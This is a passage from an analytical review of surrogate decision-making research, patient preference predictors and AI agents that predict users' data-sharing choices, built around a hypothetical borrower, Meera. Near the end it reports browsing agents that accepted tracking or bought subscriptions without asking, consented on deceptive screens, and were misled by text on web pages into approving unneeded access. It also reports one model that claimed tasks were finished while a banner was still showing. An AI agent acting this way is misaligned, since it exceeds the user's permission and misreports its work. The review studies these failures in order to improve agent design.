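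So any predictor that relies on old answers has a maximum accuracy below 100%, and a designer who doesn't know that maximum may blame the model for errors caused by users changing their minds. For data requests, designers can easily estimate it by putting the same request to the same users twice, some weeks apart.

### How much leeway patients want to give

Many patients want to give their surrogates some leeway rather than have them reproduce their choices exactly, which makes these findings less damning. Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how strictly they would want others to follow their instructions if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease (*How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, 1992). 39% would allow no leeway, 31% would give their surrogate and doctor complete leeway to override what they had written, and the rest were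 in between.

Consent to research may be the closest medical parallel to an agent's decisions, because in both cases someone else wants something from the person. For *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (2013), Kim, Kim and colleagues surveyed 503 people aged 50 or over in Michigan about four imagined dementia studies, ranging from a drug trial to experimental gene transfer. Respondents said whether they would want to take part if they could no longer decide for themselves, and then how much leeway a close relative should have to go against that answer. Depending on the study, between 57% and 71% would grant some or complete leeway, but no more than about 16% would grant complete leeway in any study.

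Kim and colleagues assigned some respondents to a day of expert talks and discussion with other participants. Afterwards, these respondents' willingness to grant leeway had held steady or risen, so the first answers were not just careless.

Respondents were much more willing to let a relative override a "yes" than a "no". Of those who wanted to take part in a study, 74% to 81% would let a relative keep them out of it, while only 36% to 43% of those who did not want to take part would let a relative enrol them. If users feel the same about their data, an agent should need better evidence to override a likely "no" than a likely "yes". That shouldn't be assumed, though, because being refused a loan would harm Meera more than missing a trial would harm most volunteers. The agent can ask her about both kinds of override when she sets it up.

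Some patients care about who makes the decision as well as whether it matches their own. As the research on living wills showed, large majorities of patients in two studies wanted their family and doctor to have the final word on resuscitation. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes patients as wanting the right treatment, but also wanting to involve their family and spare them distress. In its interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Five said they had gone by the patient's best interests and would have had no use for a prediction of the patient's preferences.

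This leeway helps to justify a role for families even when they predict badly. A daughter who guesses wrong may still be the person her father wanted to decide. It gives little support for letting software decide, because the respondents in these studies were giving leeway to relatives and doctors they knew. Users might well trust an agent in the same way, but its designer would need to find out whether they do.

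### What 68% means for substituted judgment

Shalowitz and colleagues concluded from their review that the results undermine the claim that surrogates deserve their role because they can predict what patients want. That seems right, and the comparison with fixed answers makes the claim look even weaker. The comparison also gave researchers a reason to try predicting patients' choices with algorithms instead.

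Over 90% of the scenarios in the review concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life, and the surrogates answered on their own about an imagined illness, so the figure does not show that a third of real decisions go against patients' wishes. *Family decision making at end of life* (2005), a review of 51 studies, found that families preferred to decide as a group. It also found that accuracy varied with the task, rising in more extreme scenarios, when people had to choose one option or the other, and when researchers specifically told surrogates to use substituted judgment.

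*Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making* (Spalding, 2021) examines 25 studies. They generally agree that surrogates predict poorly, but their methods are uneven in quality and their findings may not generalise. Spalding recommends standardised scenarios, more than one way of collecting data, and more attention to how surrogates reach a decision. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares the standard experiment to the "Newlywed Game", the American television show in which spouses guess each other's answers, and argues that the preoccupation with accuracy has distracted scholars from how surrogates really decide. Real surrogates may do better than the experiments suggest, since they can consult doctors and often have some days to think, or worse, because they are frightened and exhausted.

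The average also counts all mismatches equally. A surrogate's wrong choice matters little to a patient who was almost indifferent between two treatments, but it may override what matters most to a patient with a firm religious objection. A more useful study would record how strongly each patient held the preference and whether it stayed the same in a second interview. Agent designers can easily collect both from users.

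The experiments judge surrogates by whether they match the patient's own answer, so they already assume the standard of substituted judgment. Low accuracy is therefore a reason to look for better predictions, but it does not settle whether the patient's choice is the right target, a question on which Broström and other philosophers disagree. Low accuracy would count against the standard in practice if nobody could ever predict well enough to use it. The accuracy needed depends on the decision and on who else could make it. Wilkinson and colleagues note that most jurisdictions require enough confidence about an incapacitated patient's wishes, rather than certainty.

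For an unconscious patient, the alternative to a relative is often a doctor, and Meier and colleagues cite evidence that doctors predict patients' choices less accurately than relatives do. So a relative who is right two thirds of the time may be the best person available. A guess that uncertain is harder to justify for Meera's agent, because it can usually ask her.

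## Predicting patients' choices with algorithms

Surrogates' 68% accuracy is low enough that a simple rule might match it. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested one based on surveys of Americans. The rule ignored everything about the individual except the prognosis. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it.

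They then applied the rule to the scenarios from earlier surrogate studies that gave enough detail. The rule, which was based on opinion polls, matched 78.5% of patients' answers and the surrogates matched 78.4%, so the surrogates had no measurable advantage from knowing the patients. Both figures are above the usual 68%, probably because many of the usable scenarios were easy ones about coma or the patient's current health.

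### A predictor built from a survey

Annette Rid, a bioethicist, and David Wendler developed this idea into the patient preference predictor, a statistical model that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, describe how to build and use one:

1. Researchers survey a representative sample of adults, with 110 to 130 questions each. Most of the questions are about the person, including age, education, religion, health, attitude to death and experience of hospitals.
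2. Each person also considers 10 to 20 scenarios and says whether they would want treatment, and how strongly. A scenario specifies how impaired the patient is, how burdensome the treatment would be, and how likely and how lasting each outcome is.
3. Statisticians fit a model that links people's characteristics to their answers.
4. When nobody knows what a patient would want or which treatment is best, the clinician enters the patient's characteristics and condition. The model returns the probability that the patient would want the treatment.

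Rid and Wendler give the example of a 57-year-old, college-educated woman who is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. They expect the model to predict patients' choices more accurately than surrogates do, because assuming that a patient would choose what the average person would is already as accurate as relying on a surrogate, and including individual characteristics should improve the prediction.

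They also warn that relatives would have to supply much of the information about the patient, and a religious son, for example, might overstate how religious his mother was. People who refuse to discuss death may also refuse the survey, and they are unlikely to leave instructions, so the model could be least reliable for the patients who most need it.

### A model of one person

Ten years later, Rid and Wendler joined a larger group that proposed a personalised version. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, would take a large language model and train it further on text by or about one patient, a process called fine-tuning. The text could come from several sources:

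- the patient's emails, blog posts, social media and medical records, or transcripts of conversations with doctors;
- the patient's answers to questions about imagined treatments;
- choices the patient made in games designed to reveal how they trade one value against another;
- relatives' answers about the patient, usually collected after the patient loses capacity.

Developers could also start from a model already trained on population surveys, and repeat medical records more often in training to give them more influence. The finished model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly they would want it, and how much they would want their family involved. Earp and colleagues discuss the case of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population model might predict that most young women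 would refuse tube feeding, while a model trained on her own writing might predict that she would accept it.

Such a model needs very private material. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) recommend getting the patient's permission in advance and note that developers can run the model locally, so that no data leaves the premises. A data-sharing agent might likewise have to read Meera's most private records to learn which ones she wants to keep private.

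The designer must also decide what the model should predict. Earp and colleagues say that it should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even where fear or weakness of will would have led the patient to choose differently. The available data may not record those values. A team that planned a resuscitation predictor at a university hospital wrote on a BMJ blog that they could train it on the resuscitation status patients had or on the status they would have wanted. Hospitals have plenty of data on the status patients had, but much less on what they would have wanted. The designer of an agent must similarly choose between a user's past clicks and her considered answers.

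### What the tests have found

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss study, was the first proof of concept with machine learning. It used survey data from 1,811 people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners did, with an average accuracy of up to 70.6% on people left out of the training data.

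This is good evidence that software can outperform a spouse on this question, but weaker evidence that its predictions reflect much about the individual, because always giving the most common answer might have scored nearly as well. None of the three models was a language model trained on a person's own writing.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested the language model GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, cost and side effects on health. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. In another experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. A later conference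 abstract by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, describes the 70% as accuracy for average choices and says it remains unclear whether language models can predict how individuals differ.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict a respondent's decisions about who should receive a kidney after seeing 20 of that respondent's other decisions. The examples brought little or no systematic improvement in the models' predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same examples was about 82% accurate when respondents had to choose, and 76% when they could also be undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict individual choices, but the language models did not use it.

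The highest figure comes from a very small study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 people in Singapore trained an agent based on GPT-4o as their medical proxy. The five resuscitation scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, with relatives in disagreement. The agent agreed with the participants on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). If all 75 decisions were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 93%, but the range is wider because each person made five of them. Always answering "yes" when recovery was likely and "no" near death might also have scored well.

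Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study that simulated 1,052 people using two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the study's 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, while surrogates' accuracy is the share of choices they predict correctly. If people repeat 80% of their answers, the simulations would match 85% of that, or 68%, which is the surrogates' average.

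GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may predict better. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) reports that no hospital had put an AI surrogate into clinical use as of October 2025. The National University of Singapore is developing a version of the personalised predictor, which its *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* presents as a "patient co-pilot". The tool suggests treatments and shows which of the patient's values led to each suggestion and where those values conflict.

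### Whether statistics are the wrong kind of reason

Some critics would reject a population-based predictor even if it were accurate. On a strong version of this view, which Earp and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Stephen John, decisions for a formerly autonomous person should rest only on the reasons, values and evidence that the person would have taken into account. For example, a patient's insurance status may help predict that she would refuse a ventilator, but she is unlikely to give it as her reason for refusing.

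The usual reply is that the model treats a patient's insurance status as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for or against putting her on a ventilator. Relatives reason the same way when they guess that a man would hate to be a burden because most men of his generation would, and few people think this disrespects him. The reply seems right when no better evidence exists. But a patient who disagrees with most people in her demographic group, for reasons she could have explained, will get the wrong treatment if the model uses only demographic data.

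The objection is stronger against a data-sharing agent because better evidence usually exists. If the agent could ask Meera, the fact that most borrowers of her age and income accept monthly refreshes is a poor reason to release her records.

### Whether a correct guess respects autonomy

The bioethicist Marco Annoni objects to personalised predictors too. He argues that autonomy involves taking part in a decision, so even a perfect prediction of the patient's choice would not respect it. Marchegiani (2026) traces the exchange in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. Earp and colleagues replied that a personalised predictor draws on what the patient actually said and did, and so stays connected to the patient's own values. Annoni answered that a preference has the required authority only if the patient expressed it through "some specific act of self-determination", so an attitude revealed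 in old emails does not qualify. Buchanan and Brock made a similar point when they called advance directives performative.

Annoni is right that a prediction is not a decision by the patient. This matters little when the patient is unconscious, because her husband's guess would not be her decision either, and the predictor may still get her the treatment she would have wanted. It matters much more for Meera, who can still decide. If an agent predicts that she would say yes and sends her records, she has not consented, unless she had authorised it to act on predictions within stated limits.

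The bioethicists Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style propose a better use of prediction, in which a predictor fills in a draft advance directive that the patient can correct while still competent. An agent could regularly draft rules for its user to correct in the same way. After Meera has twice revoked a lender's access, for example, her agent might propose the rule "no access to my accounts once a loan has been decided". Her approval turns this guess into an instruction only if she has read the rule.

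### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues that personalised predictors are either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the patient's messages and records contain statements that bear on the decision, the family could read them directly, along with the dates and context that fine-tuning strips away. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer based on patterns in its general training data, so the family gets a population-based prediction that looks personal. They cannot tell from the answer which case applies.

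It is more realistic to expect mixed evidence of a patient's wishes. Marchegiani imagines Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view in writing. Recently she told a close friend that she had doubts, but she hid them from her family for fear of being judged. A fine-tuned model would probably follow her more frequent statements and predict that she would want life support.

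Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a "patient preference retriever", which would search Alice's records and quote her statements for and against treatment, with dates and sources. Her family and doctors would then weigh them. The retriever is more transparent than the predictor but also more intrusive. For example, it could show Alice's family the doubts she had hidden from them. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

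The dilemma is a strong argument against relying on a fine-tuned model's answer alone, but it leaves out evidence that is useful only in combination. A hundred passing remarks about independence, pain and hospitals may together support a prediction even if no single remark settles the question. With only a list of excerpts, an exhausted family would have to work out what they imply together. A system could instead retrieve the relevant statements, make a prediction and cite them, so that the family could check both the statements and the prediction. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that cites an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live unable to communicate. A fine-tuned model might invent such an email, so the system would need to keep the originals and link to them.

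The dilemma is useful for designing a data-sharing agent. If Meera refused another lender's monthly refresh in March, the agent should remind her of that refusal instead of using it to estimate how likely she is to agree now. If it finds nothing relevant, it should tell her so and ask what she wants. Retrieval is also less intrusive here because Meera is reading her own old messages.

### People whose wishes are poorly recorded

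A predictor that is accurate on average can still serve some groups badly. Ahmad notes that in the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. This reflects both historical mistrust of medicine and cultural differences in what people want. A model trained on hospital records would learn the difference but not its causes. Forcing the model to recommend such orders at equal rates would not solve the problem, because it would override some real differences in preference.

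Equal error rates would not be enough either. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse resuscitation, the patient may die, but clinicians and relatives can still review a wrong prediction that the patient would accept it. Ahmad therefore suggests penalising the more dangerous error more heavily during training. Ahmad also warns of a "frozen self", in which the model presents a patient's outdated values as current ones.

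A personalised model should help people who differ from their group, but it may do worse for people who write little or whose language the model handles badly. Relying on relatives is also unfair to some patients. Six of the 15 people in Sim and colleagues' study could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. For a patient with no such person, even a mediocre prediction may be better than a stranger's guess.

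The fairness objection applies fully to data-sharing agents. A user with unusual views about privacy, or little history with the agent, will get worse predictions than a typical user. Like a wrong do-not-resuscitate order, a wrongful share cannot be reliably undone. The agent can ask the user, but this helps only if it detects when it has too little information about them, so designers should test the agent separately on users with short histories and on those who often refuse.

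### Advice, soft defaults and hard defaults

Rid and Wendler describe a prediction that doctors and relatives could use as advice or as a default, and never proposed leaving the decision to the software alone. Doctors would follow a "soft" default unless the family objected, and a "hard" default even if the family did object. In a survey that Wendler and colleagues published in 2016, 54% of respondents wanted their family to receive the prediction as advice, provided it made surrogates more accurate. Another 18% preferred a soft default and 7% a hard one, while 15% did not want anyone to use a predictor for them.

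A soft default uses the best available evidence while letting a daughter object that her mother changed her mind last month. But families might not feel free to object. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) argue that if the predictor worked as well as its supporters hope, doctors and relatives might be morally or even legally obliged to follow it instead of their own view of what was best for the patient.

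Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to see the prediction, that those who choose to see it should receive counselling, and that hospital policy should keep humans responsible for the decision. These measures address formal responsibility better than they address the pressure on a frightened son who has just learned that the software's prediction differs from his own judgment.

The user of a data-sharing agent can override its prediction herself, so nobody has to dispute a machine's prediction of what someone else wanted. But the override protects her only if she uses it. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, and if a user is that inattentive, the agent's prediction is effectively a hard default.

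A soft default in favour of sharing also treats silence as consent. Suppose Meera's agent tells her that it will send the lender twelve months of records at 6 p.m. unless she objects, and she is in a meeting until seven. European law requires a clear affirmative act, and her silence is not one. A soft default of refusing the extra months avoids that problem, but she might lose the loan while she is in the meeting.

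## How accurately AI predicts users' data-sharing choices

Decisions about sharing data are easier to study than decisions about resuscitation because the people concerned can speak for themselves and are willing to answer dozens of questions. Researchers use the same design as in the surrogate studies. The best results are well above the surrogates' 68%, but the software had better evidence and, in the most successful study, easier questions.

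### Predicting permissions from earlier answers

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Yuhao Wu and colleagues, November 2025) reports the closest counterpart to the surrogate experiment. Wu's team asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about permissions. Each question described an errand, such as retrieving last year's tax filing, and listed the data a tool requested for it. For each item, participants could choose to always share, share but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share.

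The predictor combined collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping recommendations, with OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model that is now old. Collaborative filtering found other participants with similar answers and gave its most confident guesses to o3-mini, which also received a description of the participant and the participant's earlier decisions. The researchers tested the predictor on questions they had held back.

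The AI's predictions matched 85.1% of 7,563 decisions by 181 participants. The participants allowed 5,244 requests and refused 2,319, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 69.3%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.67 when calculated from the reported error rates. The highest kappa for surrogates in the Michigan stroke study was far lower, at 0.18.

The predictor would have released 15.2% of the items that participants refused to share and withheld 14.8% of those they allowed. About 7% of the items it released would have been ones that participants had refused to share.

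Most of the predictor's advantage came from knowing the user's earlier decisions. When it knew only a participant's demographics, experience with AI and general attitudes, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always saying "yes". Adding decisions from one to four earlier questions raised its accuracy to 77.7%. A new user's agent would therefore be least reliable in the first days, when the user has also had the least chance to notice its mistakes.

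Accuracy also rose when the predictor could leave hard cases to the user. It reached 94.4% when the predictor decided only the 25.9% of requests it was most confident about. The best confidence threshold depends on how harmful each error is and how many questions the user will tolerate.

### What the 85% leaves out

Wu and colleagues scored only the "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of items and "never" for 10.7%. For the remaining items, more than half of the total, they wanted the assistant to ask again. For the banking tool, that share was about 62%. The 85% figure therefore covers only requests for which people were willing to give a fixed answer, and those are probably easier to predict.

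*Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026), which reuses the same data, points out that someone who did not permit automatic sharing might still have agreed if asked. Predicting that a user would agree if asked is therefore different from predicting that she is happy not to be asked, and only the second prediction gives an agent any reason to act alone. Meera might well agree to send twelve months of records but resent an agent that sent them without asking her.

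Accuracy also varied by type of data. The predictor was right every time about hobbies and fitness goals, which nearly everyone treated alike, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details and 71.4% about driving licence numbers. In finance it was 81.5% accurate overall and withheld 28.3% of the items that participants would have shared. An agent with that record would often withhold bank records that Meera needs to share to get her loan.

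Accuracy varied even more between people. It averaged 97.6% for the fifth of participants whose choices were easiest to predict and 69.7% for the fifth whose choices were hardest. For one participant it was 49%, about chance. This person shared readily for travel, health and smart-home devices, but mostly refused in finance, shopping and social life. When the predictor had seen more of the agreements, it predicted agreement everywhere, and when it had seen more of the refusals, it predicted refusal everywhere. People who discriminate carefully between requests are harder to predict than people who agree to everything, and they will also mind the errors more.

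### Predicting from a short statement

A designer might ask users what they want instead of waiting for a history to build up. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tried this with 307 smartphone users in Britain and the United States. Participants spent a median of eight minutes on a "privacy statement", answering four questions about topics such as how they balance privacy against convenience and whom they trust. Together, they then made 14,682 decisions about whether well-known apps could use their camera, contacts, location and so on.

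GPT-4o matched 66.5% of these decisions without the statements and 70.4% with them, while Mistral Medium 3 went from 67.4% to 69.9%. Always refusing would have matched about 56%, the share of requests that participants refused. For GPT-4o, the statements raised kappa from roughly 0.32 to 0.39.

The average gain was small, but the effect on individuals varied widely. When given the participant's statement, GPT-4o agreed with one person 22% of the time and with another 100% of the time. The statement raised agreement by up to 55 percentage points for some people and lowered it by up to 33 for others. In the extreme cases, Groschupp and colleagues found that people whose agreement rose tended to have blunt policies, such as granting every permission an app requests, and to follow them. Some of those whose agreement fell had described themselves as permissive and then refused most requests, or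 had done the reverse.

The gain of three or four points from a statement of values is small, but the trial of advance directives among elderly outpatients found no significant benefit from such statements. Adding eight of each participant's own decisions to the statement did not improve agreement further; it fell by about a point, and the model became stricter. Wu and colleagues found a much larger benefit from participants' history, perhaps because their participants supplied more answers and the study counted only the firm ones.

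### Results from newer models

Better models have improved predictions, though less than one might expect. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models predicted the choices of 169 Americans about messages that disclosed something private, such as a friend's recovery from domestic violence. Each scenario had nine versions of the message, from vague and anonymous to detailed and named, and participants accepted almost exactly half of all versions. When given a person's answers to six earlier scenarios, GPT-5.4 predicted 72.5% of that person's choices correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 72.0%. Without those answers, their accuracy was about 62% and 61%.

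One of GPT-5.4's wrong predictions involved a case similar to Meera's. It reasoned that people are comfortable sharing information about themselves and predicted that a participant would accept all nine versions of a message about the sender's own finances, but the participant rejected them all.

In the same test, models with eight or nine billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a user's own device, were at most about 65% accurate. Users who want more accurate predictions may therefore have to send a company their sharing history, which they might not want to share.

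*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested nine recent models without giving them any of people's past decisions. The models received people's demographics, experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time, but this figure is not comparable with the others because most questions had four or five possible answers and only an exact match counted. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy. People's stated attitudes to privacy predicted their choices less well than their experience with AI did.

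Past behaviour is better evidence of what people will choose to share. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) describes personas that researchers wrote from people's earlier answers. Personas based on questions about behaviour predicted up to 87% of individual answers in one dataset. But accuracy fell to 41 out of 58 answers when the question was whether a health and fitness app could have someone's sleeping hours. That request, like most worth worrying about, has both a real benefit and a real drawback.

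The table compares the yes-or-no studies. The kappas are approximate, calculated from the published figures, and the studies asked different questions, so the table does not rank the models.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Best fixed answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, with history | 85.1% | 69.3% | 0.67 |
| Wu and colleagues, without history | 66.9% | 69.3% | 0.31 |
| Groschupp and colleagues, GPT-4o with statement | 70.4% | 56% | 0.39 |
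| *CIDER*, GPT-5.4 with six past scenarios | 72.5% | 50% | 0.45 |
| *CIDER*, GPT-5.4 without history | 61.9% | 50% | 0.24 |

### When the user and the model disagree

All these scores count the user's answer as correct. That was a reasonable simplification in the surrogate studies, since nobody else could say whether a patient ought to want a ventilator. With data requests, one can often check whether the recipient needs the data, and people regularly share data that the recipient does not need.

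To test for over-permissioning, Wu and colleagues planted unnecessary items in a quarter of their permission questions and warned participants that the assistant or its tools might ask for too much. When participants mistakenly thought an unnecessary item was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time. Even when they had correctly left it off their list of what the errand required, they shared it about 38% of the time. The accuracy test appears to exclude the planted items, so the 85% accuracy figure may not apply to a lender that asks for twice the records it needs. A predictor trained on these answers would learn to share unnecessary data.

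Groschupp and colleagues showed each participant up to eight of the personalised GPT-4o's decisions, with its reasons. In 611 cases, the model's decision was the opposite of the participant's. After reading the reasons, participants agreed with the model in 49% of these cases, disagreed in 42%, and were unsure in the rest. When the model's decision had matched their own, participants almost never changed their minds.

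When the model disagreed with participants, they accepted its decision more often if it refused a request they had allowed (about 61% of the time) than if it approved one they had refused (27%).

So if a model contradicts a user's first answer, it is close to even odds whether the user will still hold that answer a minute later. An accuracy score based on first answers counts every such case as the model's mistake. The effect is clearest for the six requests that Groschupp and colleagues classed as sensitive, where the app had no apparent need for the access or wanted it for something unrelated to its purpose. GPT-4o's decisions on these requests get three very different scores:

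- 55% if the measure is the participant's first answer, which is no better than always refusing;
- 79% if the model also gets credit for the disagreements in which participants came round to its answer, assuming that the sample who gave feedback was typical;
- 87% if the measure is the answer the researchers considered right, which was always to refuse.

The first score measures predicted wishes in the crudest sense, as what the user would click, while the last measures the user's interests as judged by an expert. Six requests is a small sample, but it shows that the two standards can differ widely even for ordinary phone permissions. An agent that improves its first score on these requests will do so partly by approving access that serves no purpose for the user.

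The experiment cannot establish that the middle score captures the reflective answer substituted judgment should aim for, though it appears to. Participants saw only the model's argument for its own decision, and they answered a single question about whether they agreed with both the decision and the reasons. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a correct answer from a persuasive one. Persuasion alone does not easily explain why refusals convinced people so much more often than approvals, since the same model wrote the arguments for both. But the difference may also arise because people find it embarrassing to defend a careless "yes". A better test would show some users arguments for the opposite answer, ask others again without showing them any reasons, and ask everyone once more a few weeks later.

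Designers can most safely use this result by treating a user's first answers as weak evidence of how they would respond to future requests. The result does not justify letting the agent overrule a user's current answer.

### Whether people draw the line elsewhere for an agent

Predicting Meera's choices from her own clicks assumes that she would let an agent send whatever she would send herself. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *It's My Agent, Not Me* with the same 169 participants as *CIDER*. They told about half that the sender's AI assistant would share the message automatically, and the rest that the sender would share it personally. Some participants judged as the sender, others as the recipient or the person the message was about.

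Participants were less willing to accept messages that identified someone when an agent did the sharing, though they did not become more restrictive overall. People sharing their own information accepted messages that named them about 24 points less often when an agent would send them, if the message was general or moderately detailed. Recipients, however, became more willing to accept detailed messages about a third person if nobody could identify that person.

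The scenarios were imagined messages between acquaintances, and each broke an ordinary privacy norm, so the figures may not apply to sharing data with a lender or a shop. Still, an agent that learns from what its user sends by hand may overestimate what she wants it to send with her name attached. Removing names and account numbers when the recipient doesn't need them looks like a better way to respect her wishes than giving less detail.

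In the same data, a general profile of a person was of little use for predicting their choices. Guo and colleagues found that one person's answers to two different scenarios matched 64% of the time, while two different people's answers to the same scenario, in the same role, matched 59% of the time. Knowing who was answering was therefore only slightly more informative than knowing the scenario. Participants' age, attitude to AI and general need for privacy did not reliably predict how much they would accept overall, although those with a greater need for privacy were more wary of identifying details.

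### Users who help to build their agent

One response to these errors is to have users help design their own agents and correct the mistakes. Fell (2026) tried this in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* with 12 people in Britain, on the subject of household energy. GPT-5 drafted a description of each participant from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, watched the agent answer three test questions, and revised the description where the answers seemed wrong. Participants and their agents later answered new questions separately.

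Ten of the 12 users strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But on the new questions, the agents ranged from full agreement with their users to almost none. The agents never chose the neutral option, though their users sometimes did, and they resembled one another much more than the users did. On a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce, every agent that took the opposite side from its user was in favour. The interviews had not covered electric cars, so the agents relied on general principles, while users thought about needing the car in an emergency.

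Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had mostly seen tests that ended well, because the interview continued until one did. They also had reason to like something they had helped to make, and people tend to read flattering general descriptions as personal. Some participants shifted their views towards the agent's. One had supported a rule that would push poorer households to use electricity at off-peak times. After reading the agent's stated concerns about hardship, this participant concluded that it had cleverly captured "everything that I would want".

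Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, and there was no comparison group who received an agent without helping to build it. People also seldom have settled views about energy tariffs, so some of the disagreement may reflect users' own inconsistency. But the mechanism is plausible for data sharing, where few people have settled views either. If Meera spends an evening correcting her agent's summary of her attitude to lenders, her satisfaction is only evidence that she likes the summary. To find out whether the agent decides as she would, someone has to test it on requests the summary does not cover and show her the failures. Users are even less likely to notice a bias that all the agents share, because each user sees only one agent, so the designer, who can compare many, has to look for it.

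### What agents do on consent screens

An accurate prediction of a user's choice protects the user only if the agent checks it before responding to a consent screen. The browsing agents that researchers have tested often had no such step and treated consent screens as obstacles to completing another task.

In the cookie-banner test in *Machine-Readable Ads*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved very differently. Their task was to summarise a news article, so any tracking they accepted was unrelated to the user's request. *Machine-Readable Ads* also found that agents avoided paid subscriptions when they only needed to read an article, but bought one when the task was to enter a prize draw that required it. GPT-4o and Claude did so in all ten runs and Gemini in seven. The agents apparently needed no further reason to accept an agreement if it seemed to help them complete the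 task.

Sometimes the surrounding software, rather than the model, decides whether to share data. When the test site asked for the user's location, the open-source software running the three models had approved such requests in advance, so no prompt appeared. OpenAI's Operator, a separate browsing agent, rejected the request automatically. Because these defaults determined whether the site learned the user's location, better predictions of the user's wishes would not have changed the outcome.

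*BrowserArena* (2025) suggests that agents may also fail to detect privacy banners. The researchers gave several models 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably displayed such a banner. OpenAI's o4-mini and Meta's Llama 4 closed it more often than the other models that could process images. DeepSeek's R1, which could not process images, reported finishing its tasks more often than any other model, apparently without detecting that the banner was still there. The researchers recorded whether the banner went away, so their results don't show what the agents had agreed to.

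Many consent screens also use dark patterns, designs that steer people towards the choice the company wants. These can mislead an agent even though it does not get consent fatigue. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that consented on a deceptive screen to the use of its user's information for personalised advertising, without asking for confirmation.

Rates from 2025 are a poor guide to current agents, so designers should measure them again for each new model. But the weakness has outlasted at least some of the 2025 models. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that text on a web page could mislead browsing agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 into approving access their task did not require. Meera's agent could predict her answer to the lender perfectly and still give away her records on the next screen if the part of the software that clicks "approve"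 does not use the prediction.

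## Deciding when the agent acts and when it asks

Meera's agent can usually ask her, so it has to judge when a question is worth interrupting her for. Software researchers worked out the basic rule in the 1990s.

### The cost of each choice

Let p be the chance that the user would agree to a request. Let L be the cost of a wrongful share, B the cost of a wrongful refusal, and c the cost of interrupting the user. On average, the agent's three options then cost:

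- sharing: (1 − p)L
- refusing: pB
- asking: c

The agent should choose the option with the least expected harm. Let p be the probability that the user would agree to share, and let c, L and B be the harm from an interruption, a wrongful share and a wrongful refusal. The agent should share without asking when p is above 1 − c/L, and refuse without asking when p is below c/B. If a wrongful share is ten times as bad as an interruption and a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, the agent shares above 0.9, refuses below 0.25 and asks in between. At p = 0.8, for example, the expected harm is 2c from sharing, 3.2c from refusing and c from asking, so the agent should ask.

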